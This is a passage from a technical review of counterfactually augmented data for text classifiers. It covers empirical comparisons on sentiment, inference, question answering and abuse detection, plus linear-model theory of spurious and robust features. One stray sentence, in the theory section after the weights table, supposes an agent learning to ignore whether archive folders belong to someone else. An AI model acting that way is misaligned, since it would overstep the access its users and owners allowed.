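| ELMo | 79.1 → 78.4 | 69.5 → 70.0 | 82.0 → 87.2 |
| BERT | 80.0 → 85.1 | 79.3 → 82.9 | 85.3 → 89.4 |

CAD did better in 14 of the 15 comparisons, even though the ordinary training set contained twice as many independently written reviews. In the exception, ELMo on Amazon, it did 0.7 points worse. Averaged over the three sources, the gain was more than 12 points for naive Bayes and the Bi-LSTM and about 4 for BERT. Weaker models did not always gain more. The SVM gained about as much as BERT, and ELMo gained less than 2 points. On Amazon and Yelp, naive Bayes trained with edited reviews outperformed BERT trained without them.

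For natural language inference, Kaushik and colleagues tested only on SNLI and their own edits, so their results don't show whether training on CAD helps with sentences from another source. BERT trained on 8,300 CAD examples correctly classified 64.6% of the pairs with an edited premise, compared with 44.6% when trained on the same number of ordinary SNLI examples and 54.3% when trained on all 500,000. On unedited SNLI pairs, training on CAD gave lower accuracy than training on the same number of ordinary examples (73.5% versus 77.8%).

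### The same number of ordinary examples

Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, ran that test. They used the CAD that Kaushik and colleagues had collected and compared three training sets:

- 8,300 examples of CAD, made up of seed examples and their edits
- 8,300 ordinary SNLI examples, drawn at random five times to average out luck in the draw
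- the 1,700 seed examples alone

Their model was RoBERTa, which has BERT's design but was pretrained on more text. They trained it 20 times in each round, with different settings, and compared median scores. The OOD test was MNLI, an inference dataset whose premises come from ten kinds of text instead of photo captions.

The models trained on CAD beat those trained on the seeds alone, but they did no better than those trained on 8,300 ordinary examples. The pattern was similar on most of the smaller tests of particular skills. On a negation test, the models trained on CAD did worse than even those trained on the seeds. Huang and colleagues suggested that the edits had helped on MNLI by making the training set larger and its wording more varied, which ordinary examples do at least as well.

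The advantage of CAD disappeared on MNLI, even though on edited SNLI pairs, BERT trained on the same 8,300 CAD examples had outscored BERT trained on ordinary data by nearly 12 points (67.1% against 55.4%). The two studies used different models, which may explain some of the difference. Even so, a large gain on edited test pairs is poor evidence of a gain on text from a new source. Edited pairs test whether a model responds to one kind of change in one kind of text, while a new source also brings new vocabulary, new topics and longer sentences.

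### The price of an edit

Comparing equal numbers of edited and new examples is fair only if both cost the same. *More Bang for Your Buck* (Khashabi, Khot and Sabharwal, 2020) varied their relative cost, using the yes/no questions in BoolQ. Crowd workers added or removed up to four words in a question to try to reverse its answer. The researchers asked them to keep editing until a RoBERTa model had low confidence in the right answer. Other workers then answered the edited questions, and the researchers dropped those the workers disagreed on. This expanded 4,000 seed questions into 17,000. The researchers also kept edits that left the answer unchanged, so the dataset is not pure CAD.

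Let a new question cost 1 unit and an edit cost *r* units. A group of *c* questions, one seed and its edits, then costs 1 + (*c* − 1)*r*, and a budget *b* pays for *C* groups, where

*b* = *C* × (1 + (*c* − 1)*r*).

With a budget of 1,500 units and three edits for each seed, the formula gives these training sets:

| Price of an edit, compared with a new question | Seed questions | Questions in total |
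|---|---|---|
| No edits bought | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| The same | 375 | 1,500 |
| 60% | about 536 | about 2,140 |
| One third | 750 | 3,000 |

Cheaper edits therefore buy a larger training set with fewer independent questions. Khashabi and colleagues trained RoBERTa on such sets and tested it on Gardner and colleagues' BoolQ contrast set, on 260 yes/no questions from another dataset, MultiRC, and on ordinary BoolQ questions. Edits were better value as long as each cost no more than about 60% as much as a new question. Khashabi's team paid $0.20 per edited question and estimated that a new one would cost about $0.60. At those prices, they put the advantage of edits at about 10% on the contrast set and 5% on MultiRC.

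When edits cost as much as new questions, their advantage mostly disappeared. One experiment fixed the total at 3,700 questions and varied how many were edits. On two of the three tests, accuracy was the same whether the questions were all independent or came in groups of four built on about 950 seeds. Another experiment treated edits as free and added up to three to each of 1,000 seeds. Accuracy rose with each additional edit per seed, most clearly on the contrast set and on ordinary BoolQ questions.

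Khashabi and colleagues thought the equal-price result encouraging. An edit that is as good as a new example is valuable to someone who works with a rare language or has only a few real user questions, and who may be unable to get more ordinary examples. Huang and colleagues cited the same study as evidence that edits bring little benefit once size and cost are equal. They assumed that an edit takes a crowd worker about as long as a new example, and saw "no obvious value" in paying for edits as training data under the methods then in use. Both conclusions are reasonable, because the value of edits depends on whether more ordinary examples are available.

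The assumption about price matters a great deal here, but little evidence supports it. The $0.60 is an estimate, not a price Khashabi and colleagues paid. Another 2020 study, co-authored by Bowman, found that edits and new examples cost about the same for inference data. Kaushik and colleagues' 94 cents per edited example includes checking and rejected work, so it isn't comparable with either figure.

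### Larger training sets and stronger models

Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, tested whether edits become more or less useful as their number grows, which an average over one training set cannot show. They trained models on increasing amounts of CAD from both projects and compared them with models trained on equal amounts of ordinary data.

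For inference, models trained on CAD did better on MNLI than models trained on ordinary SNLI data when there were fewer than about 2,000 examples. With more examples, CAD's scores levelled off while SNLI's kept rising and overtook them. This helps explain why Huang and colleagues, with 8,300 examples, found no advantage. For BoolQ models tested on MultiRC, CAD and ordinary questions did about equally well at 1,000 examples, but adding more CAD lowered the scores. Joshi and He suspected that the model had overfitted to the few edit types in the data. Their broader explanation for both results is that editors keep making the same kinds of change, so a model can learn to rely on the words they alter and neglect other robust features.

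This doesn't contradict Khashabi and colleagues' finding that adding edits to a fixed set of seed questions helps, most clearly on tests that resemble the training data. Joshi and He instead held the total number of questions constant, so each edit replaced an ordinary question.

They also compared two models on MNLI:

| Model | Ordinary SNLI examples | CAD |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 59.7 | 60.2 |
| RoBERTa | 73.8 | 70.0 |

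Each figure is the mean of five runs. The half-point gain for BERT is smaller than the variation between runs, so it may not be a real effect. The loss of 3.8 points for RoBERTa is about three times that variation. Joshi and He suggest that better pretraining lets a model learn robust features from the few ordinary examples that reveal them, which leaves less for the edits to add. Switching from BERT to RoBERTa added 14 points, far more than any effect of the edits.

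### Sexism and hate speech

Most of the good news about CAD after 2020 comes from software that detects abusive posts. Sen, Samory and colleagues (2021), in *How Does Counterfactually Augmented Data Impact Models for Social Computing Constructs?*, trained classifiers for sentiment, sexism and hate speech. In one of their pairs, "Females should not commentate on sport" becomes "AI should not commentate on sport". They kept the training sets equal in size by replacing some ordinary posts with edited ones, half of the total for sentiment and hate speech and a quarter for sexism. The scores below are for BERT, on an F1 scale out of 100 that gives both classes equal weight:

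| Task | Same source, ordinary data → CAD | New source, ordinary data → CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 89 → 85 | 83 → 85 |
| Sexism | 84 → 81 | 56 → 66 |
| Hate speech | 98 → 93 | 63 → 66 |

On all three tasks, training on CAD lowered scores on the original source and raised them elsewhere, as Kaushik and colleagues had seen with BERT. A simpler model based on word counts gained much more on new sentiment data, rising from 58 to 74. Sen and colleagues also examined which words this simpler model weighted most heavily. Training on CAD moved emotional words up the list for sentiment and gendered words up the list for sexism, while words like "script" and "football" had ranked high without it. They also varied the share of edited posts in this model's training data. Scores on new sources rose until edited and ordinary posts were evenly mixed, then fell.

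The study also tested the models on posts with irrelevant edits, such as words swapped for synonyms. For sentiment and sexism, these edits hurt models trained on CAD no more than the others. The study concluded that this was true in general, but for hate speech, synonyms lowered the score of the model trained on CAD from 93 to 85, while the model trained on ordinary data fell only from 98 to 96. Training on label-changing edits may have made the CAD model too sensitive to small changes of wording.

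The gain on sexism has a cost too. In *Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias* (Sen, Samory and colleagues, 2022), the researchers tested similar models on posts that mention a gender or another identity, whether or not the post is abusive. They also used HateCheck, a set of 3,728 short posts written to cover 29 kinds of hard case. These are BERT's error rates in percent, with ordinary training data first and CAD second:

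| Test | Harmless posts wrongly flagged | Abusive posts missed |
|---|---|---|
| Sexism, posts with gendered words | 16 → 37 | 64 → 33 |
| Sexism, HateCheck posts about women | 32 → 49 | 57 → 41 |
| Hate speech, posts with identity terms | 36 → 43 | 44 → 24 |
| Hate speech, HateCheck | 24 → 8 | 35 → 13 |

In the first three rows, the models trained on CAD caught more abuse partly by flagging more posts of every kind. On the posts with gendered words, F1 rose from 57 to 65, but the average of the share of sexist posts caught and the share of harmless posts left alone rose less, from 60% to 65%. The model trained on CAD scores better overall, but it is also more likely to flag a post in which a woman describes sexism she has faced.

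The design of the edits probably contributed. For sexism, crowd workers only turned sexist posts into harmless ones, never the reverse, and about four fifths of their edits changed a gendered word. A model could therefore learn to treat a word like "females" as a sign of sexism. The balance of the training sets may also have contributed, because half of the posts in the CAD set were sexist, compared with 44% in the ordinary set.

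The last row fits this account. The hate speech data had edits in both directions, and more than half of them changed an emotional word. The model trained on those edits learned not to flag posts such as "I absolutely adore Muslims", which the model trained on ordinary data flagged. Sen and colleagues recommend a mixture of edit types for this reason.

### Edits by language models

In *People Make Better Edits*, Sen, Assenmacher and colleagues (2023) compared human edits with edits by ChatGPT and two older systems, Polyjuice and Flan-T5. They trained RoBERTa on equal amounts of data from each source of edits and tested it on several new datasets. Human edits gave the best results for hate speech, and a mixture of human and machine edits gave the best results for sexism. ChatGPT's edits worked almost as well as human edits, while those of the other two systems did poorly.

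The main fault was that many machine edits had not changed the correct label. Flan-T5, for example, turned "Men are more willing to take risks than women" into a claim that they are less willing, which is no less sexist. Two of the researchers checked samples by hand and found that ChatGPT's edits had not changed the label in 14% of cases for sexism and 42% for hate speech. The researchers deliberately left such errors in the training data to see how well a fully automatic process would do. With human review, the gap between ChatGPT and people might have been smaller.

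This study also uses a RoBERTa baseline that did not look hard to beat in 2020. ChatGPT itself, given a few examples and no further training, often classified posts better than the RoBERTa models did. It did badly on a sexism dataset released after ChatGPT's launch, which suggests it may have seen some of the older tests in its training.

Later experiments have used newer models to write the edits, but the classifiers trained on them are often small. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, Román Jaimes (2025) had GPT-5-mini edit SNLI premises without changing the hypotheses, and kept only the edits that two language models both approved. The classifier was ELECTRA-Small, a compact relative of BERT, which had already been trained on SNLI. Further training on 14,631 pairs raised its contrast consistency from 63.5% to 81.0%.

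That training also lowered accuracy on ordinary SNLI examples from 89.4% to 84.1%. Román Jaimes also tried mixing in an equal number of ordinary examples, redrawn at random for each pass through the data. This raised accuracy to 88.4%, and consistency was still 81.0%. Mixing thus seems to prevent much of the accuracy loss on the original source. The study does not show whether the pairs help on new sources, because the 468 test pairs came from the same process as the training pairs.

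In *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages*, Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) had three open models write edits in six languages and added them to the training data of a multilingual version of BERT. The baseline was trained on the original examples alone, so it had less data and should have been easy to beat. With all six languages in the training data, the edits raised accuracy in 14 of 18 comparisons on inference but in only 8 of 18 on sorting sentences by topic. Accuracy fell in every Swahili comparison, by up to 8 points. The researchers trace the losses to faulty edits, many of which changed the classifier's output without changing the correct label.

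*Macro* (2026) improves the edits that a language model writes, and it reports gains on two multilingual datasets where edits from a simpler method had lowered accuracy by 0.8% and 2.2%. The gains were small because training on the original examples had already captured most of the possible improvement. Neither multilingual study compared the edits with the same number of new ordinary examples, so their results show only what edits add for someone who already has the original examples.

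### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement disappears when we set aside tests on edited examples and comparisons with the seeds alone. These are the results of the comparisons on new sources in which CAD and ordinary data were equal in number:

| Task and study | Model | New source | Change with CAD, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, Kaushik and colleagues | BERT | Amazon, Twitter, Yelp | +5.1, +3.6, +4.1 |
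| Sentiment, Sen and colleagues | BERT | Tweets | +2 |
| Sexism, Sen and colleagues | BERT | Social media posts | +10 |
| Hate speech, Sen and colleagues | BERT | Tweets | +3 |
| Inference, Joshi and He | BERT | MNLI | +0.5 |
| Inference, Joshi and He | RoBERTa | MNLI | −3.8 |
| Inference, Huang and colleagues | RoBERTa | MNLI | No gain |

The gains all come from tasks in which a model judges the tone or intent of a single text. BERT gained 2 to 10 points on those tasks and almost nothing on inference, so model strength cannot fully explain the difference. Reviewers probably express their opinions in a limited range of words and phrases, which a few thousand edits can cover fairly well. But whether one sentence follows from another can depend on almost any word in either, from a number to a preposition, and editors will miss most of these possibilities.

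Model strength may also matter, since training on edited pairs made RoBERTa worse on the same inference task where it left BERT about the same. Two models on one task are weak evidence of a trend, though, and RoBERTa did benefit from human edits in the 2023 study of abusive posts. Today's language models have had far more pretraining than either. If Joshi and He are right about why RoBERTa gained nothing, ordinary edits of this kind should help current models even less on inference, but this is only a prediction.

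The choice of test sets may also have biased the results. CAD should help most where the old spurious features stop working. The word "horror" doesn't help classify reviews of hairdryers or restaurants, so a model that relied on it loses accuracy on Amazon and Yelp. MNLI differs from SNLI in subject matter, but its hypotheses were collected in much the same way, so some of the habits that produced artifacts in SNLI probably recur there. A model trained on ordinary SNLI data can then still score well using its shortcuts, and a model that has unlearned them has little advantage.

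Whether edited pairs help depends less on the size of the training set than the learning curves suggest. The limit of about 2,000 examples applies to natural language inference, but Kaushik and colleagues still found gains with 3,400 film reviews, and the hate speech data that Sen and colleagues used in 2021 contained about 12,000 ordinary posts. The benefit probably depends on how soon the edits become repetitive, which will vary with the task and the instructions to editors.

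For anyone deciding what data to buy, the value of edited pairs depends mostly on the baseline. Adding human edits to the seed examples has usually improved on the seeds alone, in sentiment, inference and question answering. Compared with the same number of new ordinary examples, edits have done better on sentiment and abuse, but the same or worse on inference. On a fixed budget, the result depends on the relative price of edits and new examples. Edits did better on BoolQ because they were cheaper, so the same money bought up to twice as many questions. For film reviews, edits are more expensive than ordinary labelled reviews, which cost almost nothing. The published comparison on Amazon, Twitter and Yelp used only 3,400 of the 19,000 available ordinary reviews, so it does not show whether the edits would have beaten all the ordinary data the researchers already had.

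## Theory: when pairs remove a spurious feature and when they hide a robust one

A label-changing edit weakens the link between the label and every feature the editor leaves unchanged. This helps if those features are spurious and hurts if they are robust, which may be why training on edited pairs worked better for film reviews than for inference. Joshi and He formalized the argument in a small mathematical model.

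In one example, the premise describes a lady standing next to her two children, who are eating a pizza. It entails the hypothesis "The two children near the lady are eating something". An editor changes "eating" to "drinking", and the hypothesis now contradicts the premise. The word "two" appears in both versions, so it doesn't help a classifier tell them apart. But the editor could instead have changed "two" to "three", and a classifier that has learned to ignore numbers would get that version wrong.

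### A classifier with three features

In the model, the label *y* is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Each feature equals *m* × *y* plus normally distributed noise with a variance of 1, where *m* is the feature's strength. Joshi and He allow any number of features, but three are enough here: two robust ones, *r*₁ and *r*₂, and a spurious one, *s*. All three predict the label in the training data. In text from a new source, *r*₁ and *r*₂ still predict it, but *s* is pure noise.

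The classifier multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and predicts the sign of the total. Least-squares regression chooses the weights that minimise the average squared difference between this total and the label. With unlimited data, the solution is

*ŵ* = Cov(*x*, *x*)⁻¹ Cov(*x*, *y*),

where *x* is the list of features, Cov(*x*, *y*) contains the covariance of each feature with the label, and Cov(*x*, *x*) contains the variances and covariances of the features. In this model the covariance of a feature with the label is its strength, and the solution simplifies to

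weight = strength ÷ (1 + sum of all squared strengths).

Let the strengths be 0.50 for *r*₁, 0.87 for *r*₂ and 1.00 for *s*. The squares of the two robust strengths add up to 1, so the robust features together are exactly as informative as the spurious one. The squares of all three add up to 2, and each feature gets a weight equal to a third of its strength. This includes *s*, because the training data contain no evidence that it will stop being predictive.

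The training set now gains an edited copy of every example. Joshi and He's ideal editor shifts each robust feature by twice its strength towards the other class, which on average makes the copy as typical as possible of its new label, and leaves *s* unchanged. In the original, *s* contributes *s* × *y* to the covariance with the label, and in the copy it contributes *s* × (−*y*), so the two cancel. The covariance between *s* and the robust features also averages out to zero, so *s* has no indirect use either. Its weight is therefore zero, and the robust features get the weights they would have had without *s*.

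If the editor shifts only *r*₁, the same cancellation applies to *r*₂. The regression cannot distinguish a robust feature that nobody edited from a spurious one:

| Training data | Weight on *r*₁ | Weight on *r*₂ | Weight on *s* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary examples | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.33 |
| Pairs in which *r*₁ and *r*₂ both change | 0.25 | 0.43 | 0 |
| Pairs in which only *r*₁ changes | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |

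In the same way, an agent trained on archive folders that differ only in their backup logs could learn to ignore whether a folder belongs to someone else.

### How much of the robust signal must editors change?

Whether partial edits are better than none depends on what they leave out. Let *p* be the share of the robust signal, measured in squared strength, that editors change. In the example above, *p* is 0.25. Joshi and He define a classifier's error as the average squared difference between its total and the ideal classifier's total on data from the new source.

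A classifier trained on ordinary data gives each robust feature a weight of 1/3 instead of 1/2, and gives *s* a weight of 1/3 instead of zero. The lower weights on the robust features add 2/36 to the error and the weight on *s* adds 1/9, for a total of 1/6.

For partial edits, the average square of the ideal total is 1/2. The average square of the partial classifier's total is *p*/(1 + *p*), and so is the average product of the two totals. The error is therefore

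1/2 + *p*/(1 + *p*) − 2*p*/(1 + *p*) = (1 − *p*) / (2(1 + *p*)).

The model also implies how often each classifier predicts the right label:

| Share of the robust signal edited | Error | Accuracy on the original source | Accuracy on a new source |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edited copies | 0.167 | 92% | 76% |
| 25% | 0.300 | 69% | 69% |
| 50% | 0.167 | 76% | 76% |
| 90% | 0.026 | 83% | 83% |
| 100% | 0 | 84% | 84% |

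So partial edits are better than none on a new source only if they cover more than half of the robust signal. Even complete edits lower accuracy on the original source, from 92% to 84%, because *s* was useful there. Sen and colleagues saw the same trade-off with BERT in 2021.

Joshi and He's Proposition 1 puts the break-even point at about 0.767, but the correct value for their model is 0.5. The difference comes from one step in their proof, where they treat the edited and unedited robust features as uncorrelated in the test data. In their model, both features depend on the label, so they tend to have the same sign. Leaving out this correlation raises the calculated error from 0.30 to 0.45 at *p* = 0.25 and from 0.026 to 0.074 at *p* = 0.9. With either formula, editing a quarter of the signal is worse than editing nothing, and editing nine tenths is better.

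Fan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Unlock the Potential of Counterfactually-Augmented Data in Out-Of-Distribution Generalization*, reached the same result using Fisher's linear discriminant, which finds the direction that best separates two classes. They measured how closely each classifier's direction matches the ideal one. With the strengths used here, their formula also gives a threshold of 0.5.

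The threshold falls as the spurious feature gets stronger. If the feature's squared strength is *k* and the robust total is still 1, both calculations give a break-even share of 1/(1 + *k*). Editors must cover a quarter of the robust signal when *k* is 3 and three quarters when *k* is 1/3. Edited pairs therefore help most when the original data is badly biased.

Fan and colleagues call the neglect of unedited features "myopia" and use it to explain why edited pairs help less with inference than with sentiment, since editors miss more of the robust features in inference. This is plausible, but none of these studies measured *p* for a real dataset. Fan and colleagues' own experiments also fit the explanation imperfectly. CAD generally beat the same number of ordinary examples on both tasks, except with the Bi-LSTM on inference, whereas Huang and colleagues had found no such advantage.

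### Better classifiers and better mixtures

A more powerful classifier than linear regression would do no better in this model. When half of the training data consists of edited copies, *r*₂ and *s* add no information about the label beyond what *r*₁ provides, so even the best possible classifier for that data would ignore them.

*PairCFR* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives an informal argument that training with cross-entropy, the usual loss for neural classifiers, favours the feature that was edited between the members of a pair. Raising the weight on a feature that both members share pushes their scores in the same direction, so one prediction improves and the other gets worse. Raising the weight on the edited feature separates their scores.

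Changing the data does help. Suppose the two robust features are equally strong, and half of the editors change *r*₁ while the other half change *r*₂. Each robust feature then keeps half of its covariance with the label, and *s* still keeps none. In the linear model, accuracy on the new source is about 83%, compared with 76% if every editor changes *r*₁ and the number of edits is the same. This is the best theoretical reason to vary the edits. Joshi and He also found that adding edit types improved accuracy on MNLI with the amount of data fixed.

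Adding ordinary examples has a less clear effect, because it preserves the covariance with the label of both spurious features and robust ones that editors overlooked. If edited copies make up a share *a* of the training set, with *a* no more than half, each unedited feature keeps 1 − 2*a* of its original covariance with the label. With equal numbers of originals and copies, none remains. With 1,707 edited film reviews and 19,000 original ones, about 84% remains, both for "horror" and for any robust word that editors overlooked.

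Fan and colleagues show that it still helps to take a weighted average of the classifier trained on originals, which uses every feature, and the one trained on pairs, which uses only the edited features. If editors cover half of the robust signal, each classifier alone is right 76% of the time on a new source, and the best average is right 79% of the time. But the best weights depend on how strong the spurious and unedited features are, which nobody knows for real text.

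### Causes, effects and noise

Joshi and He's model assumes that classifiers use spurious features. In *Explaining the Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues (2020) found that this depends on whether the text causes the label or the label causes the text.

In the causal interpretation, the text determines the label, because an annotator labels the text after reading it. Let *x*₁ be a feature that affects the label, such as the reviewer's words of praise, and *x*₂ one that doesn't, such as the film's genre. A common cause *z* influences both. If the classifier observes *x*₁ perfectly, least squares gives *x*₂ no weight, because genre adds no information about the label once the praise is known.

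This changes when the classifier observes *x*₁ with some error. Take the simplest case, in which *x*₁ and *x*₂ each equal *z* plus noise, *y* equals *x*₁ plus noise, and *z* and all the noise terms have a variance of 1. If the measurement error in *x*₁ has variance *e*, the weights are

3/(3 + 2*e*) on *x*₁ and *e*/(3 + 2*e*) on *x*₂.

Without measurement error, the weights on *x*₁ and *x*₂ are 1 and 0. At *e* = 1 they are 0.6 and 0.2, and at *e* = 3 they are equal. As the error grows further, the weight on *x*₁ approaches zero and the weight on *x*₂ approaches 0.5, because genre is then the better clue to what the reviewer wrote. Reviews are not literally observed with random error, but Kaushik and colleagues argue that a network trained on limited data represents a review's meaning imperfectly, with much the same effect.

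In the anticausal reading, the label causes the text. A reviewer has an opinion and writes words that express it, while another hidden factor, such as the film's genre, influences other words. Because the words of praise are an imperfect sign of the opinion, a classifier gives some weight to genre even without measurement error. Joshi and He's model is anticausal. Eisenstein (2022) points out in *Informativeness and Invariance* that either reading is defensible for many tasks, since one can focus on the writer's intentions or on the annotator's judgement.

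Editing breaks the link with genre in both readings. In the causal reading, the editor sets *x*₁ directly. In the anticausal reading, the researchers set the label, and the editor writes what the reviewer would have written if they had held the opposite opinion.

The second description conflicts with the instruction to make minimal edits. A reviewer who had loved a film instead of hating it would probably have singled out different scenes and written in a different tone throughout. An editor who changes only what the new label requires may leave some of those effects of the old opinion in place. In Joshi and He's model, the effects left unedited are the robust features that lose their weight.

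### Replacing words with noise

Kaushik and colleagues derived a test from their account. If editors change the words that matter, replacing those words with random ones in the training data should make a classifier rely on spurious features and do badly on data from a new source. Replacing the unedited words should reduce performance on that data less, and might even improve it.

They trained classifiers on the 1,707 original film reviews from 2019 and tested them on intact IMDb and Yelp reviews. They repeated the test with reviews in which Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007) had asked people to highlight the passages that justified the label. The table gives the change in accuracy, in points, when noise replaced all of the words in question:

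| Model and training reviews | Edited or highlighted words: same source | Edited or highlighted words: Yelp | All other words: same source | All other words: Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM, edited reviews | about −11 | −28.7 | about −10 | +1.5 |
| BERT, edited reviews | −18.4 | −31.4 | −16.1 | −13.6 |
| SVM, highlighted reviews | −11 | −16.9 | −17.3 | −14.6 |
| Longformer, highlighted reviews | −14 | −26.4 | −17.3 | +3.9 |

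The first row is the clearest example. With intact training reviews, the SVM scored 87.8% on IMDb and 79.9% on Yelp. After noise replaced the edited words, it still scored about 77% on IMDb but only about 51% on Yelp, which is no better than guessing on a balanced test. The patterns it learned from the remaining words were useful on IMDb but barely transferred to Yelp. When noise replaced the unedited words instead, the SVM scored slightly higher on Yelp than it had with intact reviews.

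The other rows are weaker evidence. BERT lost 13.6 points on Yelp when noise replaced the unedited words. Those words may contain robust features that editors left alone, as Joshi and He's account would suggest, or the random words may have disrupted a model that depends on context. On Yelp, the two kinds of noise hurt the SVM trained on highlighted reviews by similar amounts. Longformer, a relative of BERT built for long texts, followed the predicted pattern.

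In natural language inference, adding noise to the words that people had marked as important reduced BERT's accuracy on one part of MNLI from 75.6% to 53.3%, while adding noise to the other words reduced it to 70.8%. The comparison was uneven because it included only sentence pairs with at least ten marked words, and many of these had more marked words than unmarked ones. When the researchers instead chose the words using attention scores or a similar automatic method, the results did not follow the predicted pattern, so the human judgements seem to have contributed something.

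The experiment supports the claim that editors find words whose meaning carries over to new sources, but it doesn't show that they find all such words. Kaushik and colleagues describe their analysis as speculative and note that a spurious feature can remain predictive in a new source. For example, a link between genre and opinion in book reviews would probably also hold in audiobook reviews.

### How often should an edit change the label?

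In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) take a stricter view of what counts as spurious. They argue that in a language-understanding task, no single word should predict the label on its own. "Amazing" usually appears in positive reviews, but it can also be sarcastic or follow a negation. They call a task a competency problem if every label is equally likely given any one feature.

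Human writers rarely produce such data. In Gardner and colleagues' model, a writer who thinks of an example with a certain word and a negative label discards it with probability *r*. Among the remaining examples with that word, the share with a positive label is 1/(2 − *r*). If a writer discards half of the negative examples containing "amazing", 67% of the remaining examples containing it are positive. Collecting more examples from the same writer doesn't reduce this bias and only makes it easier to detect.

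Edits can correct this, but the right frequency of label changes depends on whether the originals stay in the dataset. Take a word that editors never touch, with a positive label in a share *q* of the originals. If an edit changes the label with probability *f*, regardless of the word, the share among the edited texts is

*q*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *q*)*f*.

For a word that is positive in 70% of the originals, this gives:

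| Share of edits that change the label | Positive among edited texts | Positive among originals and edited texts together |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 70% |
| Half | 50% | 60% |
| All | 30% | 50% |

How often an edit should change the label depends on whether the original texts stay in the data. Gardner and colleagues analyse the edited texts alone and recommend changing the label about half the time. CAD keeps the originals as well, so changing the label every time balances the labels.

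They tested the prediction on the contrast sets from 2020. For the median word in the BoolQ set, 43% of the edits it appeared in changed the label, and most words no longer had a detectable correlation with the answer in the edited questions. In the IMDb set, every edit changed the label, and the edited reviews had about as many words correlated with the label as the originals did.

The proof assumes that editors change each word independently and that their choice of words is unrelated to whether the label changes. Gardner and colleagues say that human edits can't meet these conditions. For instance, if editors reverse every entailment by inserting "not", they can create a correlation between "not" and the label in data that had none.

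When "amazing" stays in both versions of a review and loses its correlation with the label, Gardner and colleagues would say that a shortcut has been removed, whereas Joshi and He would say that the classifier has lost a robust feature. Which view is right depends on the purpose. The correlation should be kept for sorting real reviews, as Gardner and colleagues acknowledge, but removed for testing whether a machine understands sentences. *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (2022) makes the more general point that too little balancing leaves spurious correlations in the data, while too much discards meaningful signal.

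Eisenstein objects that correlation is the wrong test for a spurious feature. Suppose reviewers happen to like pizza, so that both "pizza" and "amazing" predict a positive label. In "the pizza was amazing", replacing "pizza" with "movie" leaves the opinion unchanged, but replacing "amazing" with "greasy" reverses it. A word can also affect the label without being correlated with it. If negation is equally common under both labels, "isn't" has no correlation with sentiment, yet removing the negation from a sentence can reverse its label. Word counts alone are therefore not enough to determine which words a classifier should ignore, and someone who understands the task has to decide.

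### Editors who guess the context

An editor also has to guess why a text looks the way it does. *Bias Challenges in Counterfactual Data Augmentation* (Mouli, Zhou and Ribeiro, 2022) shows that always choosing the most likely explanation can leave gaps in the edited data.

Their example is a classifier that judges whether a product review is helpful. Its judgment should not depend on whether the reviewer liked the product. Nine in ten reviewers are straightforward and write in a positive tone if they like the product and a negative tone if they don't. The rest are sarcastic and write in a positive tone if they dislike the product and a neutral tone if they like it.

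An editor receives a positive review and must rewrite it as if the reviewer felt the opposite. If liking and disliking are equally common, there is a 90% chance that the reviewer liked the product, so the editor assumes so and writes a negative version. A sarcastic reviewer who changed their mind would have written a neutral review, but the editor never writes one. The classifier learns to treat positive and negative reviews alike, but nothing in the edited data teaches it to treat neutral reviews the same way.

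Mouli and colleagues prove that this holds generally. When editors guess only the most likely context, the classifier never learns to ignore more than it would if they considered every context, and it sometimes learns to ignore less. Mouli and colleagues propose giving editors several plausible contexts to write from, including less likely ones.

The theorem covers edits that keep the label the same, such as changing the tone of a helpful review. It applies only by analogy to edits that change the label. An editor who reverses the sentiment of a film review probably also assumes that the reviewer is sincere, so the resulting dataset would contain few examples of sarcasm changing the meaning of praise.

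### Where real text and real networks differ

These models all assume that someone can list the features and sort them into robust and spurious ones. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) shows why this is difficult. It describes a feature by its necessity, the probability that the label would change if the feature were different, and its sufficiency, the probability that adding the feature would produce the label.

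A director's name in a film review scores low on both necessity and sufficiency, so a classifier should ignore it. But when the hypothesis "The differential will not grow" is paired with a premise that says the differential compounds to a hefty sum, the word "not" is necessary for the contradiction, because removing it changes the label. It isn't sufficient, since plenty of sentences with "not" contradict nothing. Any good classifier must use "not", even though it is one of the best-known artifacts in SNLI. The linear models don't allow for such a feature, because they treat each one as either reliable or not.

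Adjectives and negation determine sentiment in combination. "Good" and "not bad" are positive, while "bad" and "not good" are negative. If all four are equally common, neither the adjective nor the negation predicts sentiment alone, and no classifier that adds up one weight per word can get all four right. A neural network can learn the combination, but only if the training data includes negated examples, so pairs that only swap "good" for "bad" in sentences without negation are not enough.

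Fan and colleagues found errors that fit this description. They compared RoBERTa models trained on original reviews with ones trained on CAD, and noticed that the CAD-trained models tended to fail on sentences with complicated structures. One was a positive remark that begins "it's predictable, but it jumps through the expected hoops with style". The model trained on originals was 99% confident that it was positive, while the model trained on CAD leaned slightly towards negative. They picked five such sentences by hand, so the examples illustrate the problem but do not show how common it is.

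Interactions also make it hard to test one feature in isolation. To find out whether a classifier assumes that shared words mean entailment, a tester needs sentence pairs that share most of their words but aren't labeled entailment. Building these pairs brings in other difficulties, which can change how much the classifier appears to rely on shared words. Joshi and colleagues found that RoBERTa-large classified 93.6% of such pairs correctly when they came from MNLI, but only 56.2% when they came from a purpose-built test full of passives and other constructions that are rare in MNLI.

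The theory's least realistic assumptions are that data is unlimited and that the classifier starts with no knowledge of language. BERT and RoBERTa learn about numbers, negation and adjectives in pretraining, and fine-tuning on a few thousand examples may not erase that knowledge. Under the strictest version of the theory, Joshi and He's networks should have fallen to chance on edit types missing from their training data, but they did not.

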